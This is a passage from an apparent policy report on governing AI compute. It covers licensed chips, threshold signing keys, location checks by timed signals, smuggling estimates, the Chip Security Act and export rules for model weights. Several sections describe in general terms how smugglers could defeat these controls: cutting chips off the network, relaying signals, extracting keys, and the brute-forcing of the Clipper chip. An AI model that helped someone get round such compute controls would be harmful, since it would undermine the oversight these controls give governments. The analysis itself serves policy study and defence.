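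Ansari argues that governments have limited time to introduce licensed chips. Only a few companies can make advanced chips today, but if production spreads, a country that dislikes licensed chips could buy or make others. Ansari's rough guess is that this period will end between 2032 and 2036, though that depends heavily on China's progress in making its own chips.

### Can governments trust the chips?

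*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six independent layers of evidence for verifying a treaty. One layer is features built into AI chips. The others are devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think the built-in features could be the most precise layer, but they list six problems that make them hard to trust.

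Companies' security features have a mixed record so far. A graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020, though iPhones have become much harder to break into than they were in the early 2010s. Experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that companies rarely pay leading outside laboratories to attack their chips before release. More money and better security practices would help with both problems.

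The other four problems come with the task itself. Security can cost speed, which is what chip buyers mostly pay for. A government may distrust the foreign company that designed or made the chip. The chip then sits in a building controlled by the party it is supposed to restrain, like the bank's server but potentially with a whole state trying to break it. Finally, nobody can repair a flaw in finished circuits. Baker and colleagues illustrate the cost of replacement with 4 million H100s at $30,000 each:

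4,000,000 × $30,000 = $120 billion

That is a high estimate for many flaws, because firmware updates can fix some of them and a government might tolerate an attack that works on only a few chips at a time. The figure is more realistic for a flaw that lets anyone unlock every chip cheaply. Baker and colleagues favour putting some of the checks in separate devices because replacing a faulty monitor costs much less than replacing the GPU beside it. Ansari's standard for the hardware is that a state that attacks its own chips should leave evidence inspectors can find, as in nuclear inspections, which is less demanding than perfect resistance to tampering.

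### The case for licensed chips

Supporters think these drawbacks are acceptable because the alternative may be a ban on selling chips to whole countries, which would stop hospitals as well as weapons laboratories from buying them. If chips could enforce limits after the sale, a government could let a hospital buy them and stop renewing their licences if they turned up in a weapons laboratory. Petrie (2024) argues that chip makers would have a commercial reason to cooperate, since they could sell to customers they are now barred from supplying.

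*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the narrower claim that periodic authorisation would make stolen or smuggled chips less useful over time. It accepts that such features won't be perfectly secure and should only supplement export controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends working on offline licensing alongside FlexHEG, partly to reduce risks sooner.

The strength of this argument depends on the rule being enforced. Chip licences are well suited to enforcing a limit on the size of training runs, because large runs need many chips for a long time. They are a poor way to enforce a rule against using AI for fraud, since a single server is enough for fraud and the chip can't detect it.

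### Who holds the signing keys

Licensed chips give great power to whoever controls the signing key. An authority could refuse licences to a political opponent, a newspaper or a rival country's companies. A thief with the key could sign unlimited licences for anyone. If somebody destroyed every copy of the key, all the chips would stop once they had used up their allowances. A failed licensing authority could stop every AI model in a country, along with any scientific work on the same chips, whereas a failed key broker stops only the models that depend on it.

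Petrie's main answer is for each chip to store the public keys of several independent bodies, say five, and accept a licence only if enough of them had signed it. Suppose each body has a 2 per cent chance of having its key stolen in a year, and a 5 per cent chance of being unable or unwilling to sign a particular licence. If these events are independent, the results are as follows.

| Signatures needed | A thief gets enough keys in a year | Too few bodies sign a licence |
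|---|---|---|
| One, from a single body | 2% | 5% |
| Any three of five | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| All five | Less than 0.000001% | 23% |

Requiring approval from three of the five bodies is much better on both counts than relying on one. Requiring all five makes theft almost impossible but gives each body a veto. The figures would be worse if the bodies failed together, for example because they all stored their keys in the same faulty device, or because three were allied governments that agreed to punish a fourth.

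Petrie also proposes using different keys for different batches of chips. If a maker divided 4 million chips among 40 keys, a thief with one key could unlock 100,000 of them, which is still enough to train a large model. If keys are destroyed, secure backups can replace them, and licences that last for days leave time to restore a broken connection.

Requiring several signatures doesn't protect an owner from rules that all the signers support. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest a baseline of uses that chips would always allow, even without a licence, which they compare to a "bill of rights". It might permit any work on a small cluster, in which case the bank's eight GPUs would keep running whatever the authority decided. This seems to be the best protection for ordinary owners, and the authority would lose little because small clusters are hard to control anyway. But if nobody can revoke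 the baseline, nobody can reliably correct it either. Petrie and colleagues also admit that the people who write the rules may not choose to limit their own power.

Some versions give outsiders no power to stop chips from running. A FlexHEG chip could be limited to issuing signed statements, leaving governments to respond to violations in the usual ways. Baker and colleagues describe a treaty version in which a country licenses its own chips while its rival monitors every licence it issues. The rival could see licence requests from an undeclared data centre but couldn't switch it off. Governments would probably accept this more readily than a foreign off-switch, which Ansari expects countries that import chips to reject. Ansari also points out that nuclear inspectors can't shut down a country's reactors remotely.

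### The Clipper chip

Critics of government-held keys often cite the Clipper chip. The Clinton administration announced it in April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen with legal authorisation. The National Security Agency designed the chip and kept its cipher secret. Each chip had its own key, which the government split between an agency in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury.

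Splitting the keys didn't satisfy opponents, partly because both agencies belonged to the same government. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that Washington could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, also found a technical flaw. Each call included a block of data that told the police which key to request, and the receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to confirm that the block was genuine. A caller could try random blocks until one passed, which took an average of

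2¹⁶ = 65,536 attempts

or about 42 minutes on the device Blaze tested. The caller then had the government's encryption without the government's access. Few people outside the government bought Clipper telephones, and by 1996 the plan was effectively dead.

A chip licence is less intrusive than Clipper, because the authority doesn't need to see what the chip is computing. It would also be harder to avoid, because only a few companies make the best AI chips, whereas anyone who disliked Clipper could use other encryption software, some of it free. FlexHEG's designers have learned from Clipper's secrecy and want their whole design open to inspection.

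A five-member authority made up of one government's agencies would repeat Clipper's mistake on trust, however good the cryptography was. Foreign buyers would still have a reason to look for other chips, and Ansari cites a game-theory study showing that overly strict export controls can speed up a rival's own chip industry. Splitting the key therefore answers the objection about abuse only if the holders have different interests and some of them represent the people whose chips the authority can stop.

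### What private model locks contribute

Some of the technology for licensed chips, including attestation, is already on sale because companies want to protect models and data. Petrie and colleagues expect public controls to develop from these products. In their sketch, companies first adopt the technology for security, governments then require it in certain data centres, and states eventually use an improved version to check compliance with an agreement.

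Locks like the bank's could provide useful experience in the meantime. A licensed chip has to withstand attacks by its own owner, and a server in a customer's building is a closer test of that than a cloud enclave, which usually runs in a building whose owner has no wish to break it. Running hundreds of these servers would also show how often renewals fail, how long customers take to install updates and how many false alarms a tamper sensor produces.

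Private locks leave control with chip makers and developers. In Petrie's firmware design, the firmware contains the licensing authority's public key, and only the chip maker can sign new firmware. The chip maker could therefore replace that key with its own or remove the licence check. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty body might take over firmware approval, which would require the chip maker to give up control of its own product.

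Chip makers are also setting rules. NVIDIA now requires cloud companies outside the United States to run its verification tool, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Customers who object can complain to NVIDIA or buy other chips, but they have no vote on the rule.

Companies build what their customers will pay for. Developers will pay to keep their weights secret, and banks will pay to keep their loan files private. Neither has much reason to pay for a meter that reports large training runs to a regulator, or for an open design that a rival government can inspect. Those features would probably need public funding or a legal requirement.

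## Enforcing export controls with chips and model locks

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rules with trade records, tips, intelligence and visits to buyers. Some US lawmakers also want sellers to keep checking where the chips are after the sale. Model locks could support similar checks on AI models.

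Suppose the bank opens a branch in Singapore and wants a second locked server there. An export authority would want to know three things about the server, and no single tool covers all three.

| Question | Tool | What the tool can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | Inspections or timed signals | Who is using it, and for what |
| Who is using it? | Identity checks on customers, access logs and company ownership records | Whether the named customer is acting for somebody else |
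| Which model is it running? | Attestation that covers the weights as well as the program | What runs on servers that don't send attestations |

A chip can sit in a permitted country while someone in a forbidden one uses it over the internet. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were doing this with chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would pass a location check. The Commerce Department has new rules on remote access that particularly affect businesses in Malaysia and Singapore (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). NVIDIA says it is applying the rules worldwide and supports a law to authorise them explicitly.

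### The scale of chip smuggling

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together, those chips have about as much computing power as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers had in early 2026. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $13.5 billion.

The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to guess how much smuggling nobody has found. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed just over ten schemes, which give a minimum. The true total is twice the known amount if half of the smuggling is hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90 per cent is.

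Smuggling is hard to prevent because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and most of this happens outside the United States. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

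### How location checks work

US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But a smuggler who finds the tracker can throw it away, and checking on chips for years after delivery requires a different method.

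In a 2026 study, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared visits by inspectors, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and automatic methods such as GPS. They think a good method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only visits by inspectors and timed signals currently meet all four standards.

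Timed signals rely on the fact that a message can't travel faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a private key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. If *t* is the time for the round trip and *v* is the speed of the signal, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *vt* / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 kilometres. It could be in Malaysia but not in Beijing, because a round trip from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

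A smuggler in Beijing could use a computer in Singapore to relay the messages, but that would only add to the delay. The computer couldn't answer by itself without the chip's private key. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* explains that this makes the method harder to fool than GPS, though much less precise. Somebody who extracted the key through a physical attack could still use a computer in Singapore to impersonate the chip.

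Timed signals can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Twenty miles corresponds to about a third of a millisecond, and a busy network can easily add that much delay. The method therefore couldn't reliably tell a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru. It can show that a chip is not in Beijing or Shanghai, but it can't confirm that the chip is in the building named on an export licence.

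Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that NVIDIA's tool uses the confidential-computing features of its GPUs, so the signing keys that support the bank's model lock can also support export checks. But according to Voltgrid News, the tool can collect signed reports only from NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. The older H100 would need a different check.

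### What the checks cost and what they miss

The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. In every scenario, timed signals found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious signals.

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. If a data centre should have 10,000 and a fraction *q* of them are missing, the chance that a random check of *n* serial numbers finds a gap is about

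1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of an owner's chips are missing, checking for 300 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the inspectors choose the chips at random and the owner has no time to borrow replacements.

The easiest way for a smuggler to evade timed signals is to disconnect the chip. The authority can't tell why the chip has gone silent, since GPUs also fail, sit in storage or lose their connection. Suppose an authority tracks a million GPUs, and in three months 20,000 go silent for innocent reasons and 5,000 because of smuggling. Four out of five alerts would be false. BIS would need people to investigate the alerts, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. The authority could reduce the workload by starting with sites where hundreds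 of chips went silent at once.

Critics also say location is the wrong thing to measure. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve an American company's customers or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good argument against relying on location alone, but a weaker one against checking it at all, because a chip found in Beijing without a licence is worth investigating no matter who uses it.

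### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks on exported AI chips, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026 that defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Either inspections or timed signals would be enough, and the Commerce Department would decide which to require. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company statements as another option, though these would be much easier to falsify.

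Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the committee's deadlines with those in the original bill.

| Duty | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Require reports to BIS when a check can't rule out diversion, or when there are signs of tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
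| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Require stronger mechanisms if they are suitable | Compulsory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

If the Act became law in December 2026, basic checks might not start until December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until late 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training, wants the department to move faster. She also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. This is a weakness, because an owner who knows the date can move equipment beforehand, but the department could fix it in the detailed rules.

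Supporters have tried to pass the Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always approves. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add the Act and two other export-control measures to that bill. Neither of the other two depends on tracking chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block some chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt matching limits on chipmaking equipment.

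By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On December 3, Scott endorsed a group of chip bills that members of his committee wanted in the final package (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His support mattered because his committee oversees export controls, but Congress had not yet decided whether to include the Act.

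### The industry's objections and Foster's account

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, gave a different account to MIT Technology Review in November. He said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, according to Newsroom America.

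NVIDIA's own location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence, supports Foster on the narrow question of feasibility. NVIDIA is requiring cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, and says it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also describes a range of checks that the government could introduce in about a year, which would meet the bill's first deadline.

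The association has a stronger case if "feasible" means that the checks will work against smugglers. Most of those 100,000 GPUs presumably belong to customers who chose to use the tool and had no reason to cheat. According to Voltgrid News, NVIDIA has not given a start date for the new requirement or said what will happen to a company that refuses. A trial in which specialists tried to hide some of the chips would provide better evidence than either side has offered.

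### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that nobody should build kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways to get into or control a system) into chips. He mainly warned that criminals or hostile states could eventually find any such feature, which would then endanger every hospital or power company that used the chip. He cited the Clipper chip as a cautionary example. He distinguished these features from phone tracking and remote wiping, which he described as software that the owner chooses to use.

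The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill does not require a kill switch. It quotes a clause saying the bill cannot be read to require features that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, including kill switches and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. A timed-signal check does not hinder a chip in this way, because a chip that fails the check keeps working.

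Reber's argument is therefore persuasive against a built-in off-switch but applies much less to location checks. Opponents might still fear that Congress will pass the checks first and add a switch later. They have some reason to, since Foster plans a stricter bill that would require an operating licence for advanced GPUs.

### China's questioning of NVIDIA

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip the company had designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. It also said that, according to American experts, NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. NVIDIA denied that the chip had any backdoor.

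The regulator did not publish technical evidence for its accusation. It had a political reason to accuse NVIDIA, because the Chinese government wants companies to buy chips made in China. But NVIDIA couldn't easily prove its denial, since outsiders can't inspect the full design of its GPUs. A foreign government with doubts has to trust NVIDIA anyway, take its chips apart or buy from another company.

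Rejecting chip tracking would probably not have won China back as a dependable customer. The United States later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China, but Tang and Tran (2026) concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that this did not appear to be altering China's push for its own AI hardware. The effect on buyers in countries without a chip industry, who have fewer alternatives, is harder to judge.

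### Export rules for model weights

Exporters have to ship GPUs physically, but they can send a model's weights over the internet without going through customs. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 32,000 of them would take three months to reach that total.

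The rule did not cover published weights, because anyone could already download them. It also left out closed models less capable than the best open ones, since controlling those would have achieved little. Many transfers involving companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries would not have needed an individual licence.

The amount of computing used to train a model was easier to check than the model's abilities, but it measured danger only roughly. A developer with a more efficient training method could have produced an equally capable model while staying under the limit.

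On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department called it too bureaucratic and said it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The administration does not appear to have introduced another control specifically on model weights.

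The general export rules still apply to closed weights. A US developer may need a licence to send them to an embargoed country, a blacklisted company, or a recipient it knows will use the model for certain weapons or military intelligence purposes. It would probably not need one to send them to an ordinary bank in Singapore. The rules generally do not cover published weights.

### Does a locked model abroad count as exported?

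The answer matters less while most recipients don't need a licence, but it would become important if the United States controlled weights again. Since 2016, US export rules have let a company send or store unclassified technology or software abroad without this counting as an export, provided that strong enough encryption stays in place all the way to the intended recipient. No third party may have the means to decrypt the file, and the company may not deliberately store it in Russia or any country on a list that includes China.

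As long as the bank's branch holds only the encrypted weights, the developer has a good argument that it has not exported them. The argument is weaker once the key broker releases the key and the server decrypts the weights in Singapore. The developer could say that its own program is the recipient and that nobody at the bank can read the decrypted weights, but the exemption covers sending and storing a file, not running a model from it. The rules also restrict handing over a decryption key when the sender knows this will lead to an unauthorised release.

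The exemption does not mention enclaves, and the bank's staff could attack the server physically, so a cautious developer should treat the running model as exported.

An authority could instead make the lock a condition of the licence. The key broker could release the key only to the processors listed on the licence, and only after timed signals confirmed that they were near Singapore. If someone moved the server to a forbidden country, the model would stop when its current authorisation expired. This arrangement would cover the location, the named customer and the model, but it wouldn't reveal whether the bank was passing the model's answers to anyone else.

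It would also leave the branch with a working model. A lock is useful if the authority wants to stop foreigners from copying or altering the weights. If it wants to deny them what the model can do, it has to refuse the licence and also restrict access over the internet.

### Exporting chips and models as one package

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI. Groups of companies would propose packages containing chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government could support the packages it chose with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help, but the packages would still have to comply with export controls.

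These packages appeal to customers because they are convenient. A health ministry that has never built a data centre could get a working system from one group of suppliers. The US government could also use the packages to spread American technology before Chinese companies win the same customers.

A package can give the United States much more influence than a shipment of chips. Once the ministry has bought GPUs, it can keep running them with any model it likes. If it also relies on an American cloud company to operate the servers and an American developer to renew the model's authorisation, the US government could stop the system by giving orders to either company, without needing a kill switch in the chip.

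### Foreign buyers' fear of being cut off

Recent events give buyers reason to take that possibility seriously. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

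In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara sued. The case did not involve an AI model, but Nayara depended on a foreign company that had to consider sanctions imposed by its home government or by governments in its markets.

A developer can promise a foreign customer six months' notice before it withdraws a key, but the promise gives little protection if the developer's government orders it to cut off access immediately. Letting the customer run the key broker would give stronger assurance, but the developer and its government could then no longer revoke the model. CSIS asks whether technical controls on chips will preserve foreign trust in American technology. For a package, trust probably depends more on who can stop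 the system, and on what grounds, than on location checks.

Openly published models are the obvious alternative. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish strong ones, and a ministry that has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever the US or Chinese government decides. The ministry still needs hardware, so the United States could refuse to sell it more GPUs, but that would not stop it from using the ones it already has.

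The choice depends on how much better the locked model is. Let *V* be its extra value to the ministry in a year, *C* the cost of suddenly losing it, and *p* the yearly chance of that happening. A ministry that cared only about the expected cost would choose the locked model if

*V* > *pC*

If the model is worth an extra $20 million a year and losing it would cost $200 million, the ministry should accept it only if *p* is below 10 per cent. If the ministry also keeps an open model ready on its own servers for $2 million a year, and this reduces the loss from a cut-off to $50 million, the locked model is worth having as long as *p* is below 36 per cent. Open models take some customers away from American packages, but having one in reserve can also lead a ministry to buy a package it would otherwise have refused.
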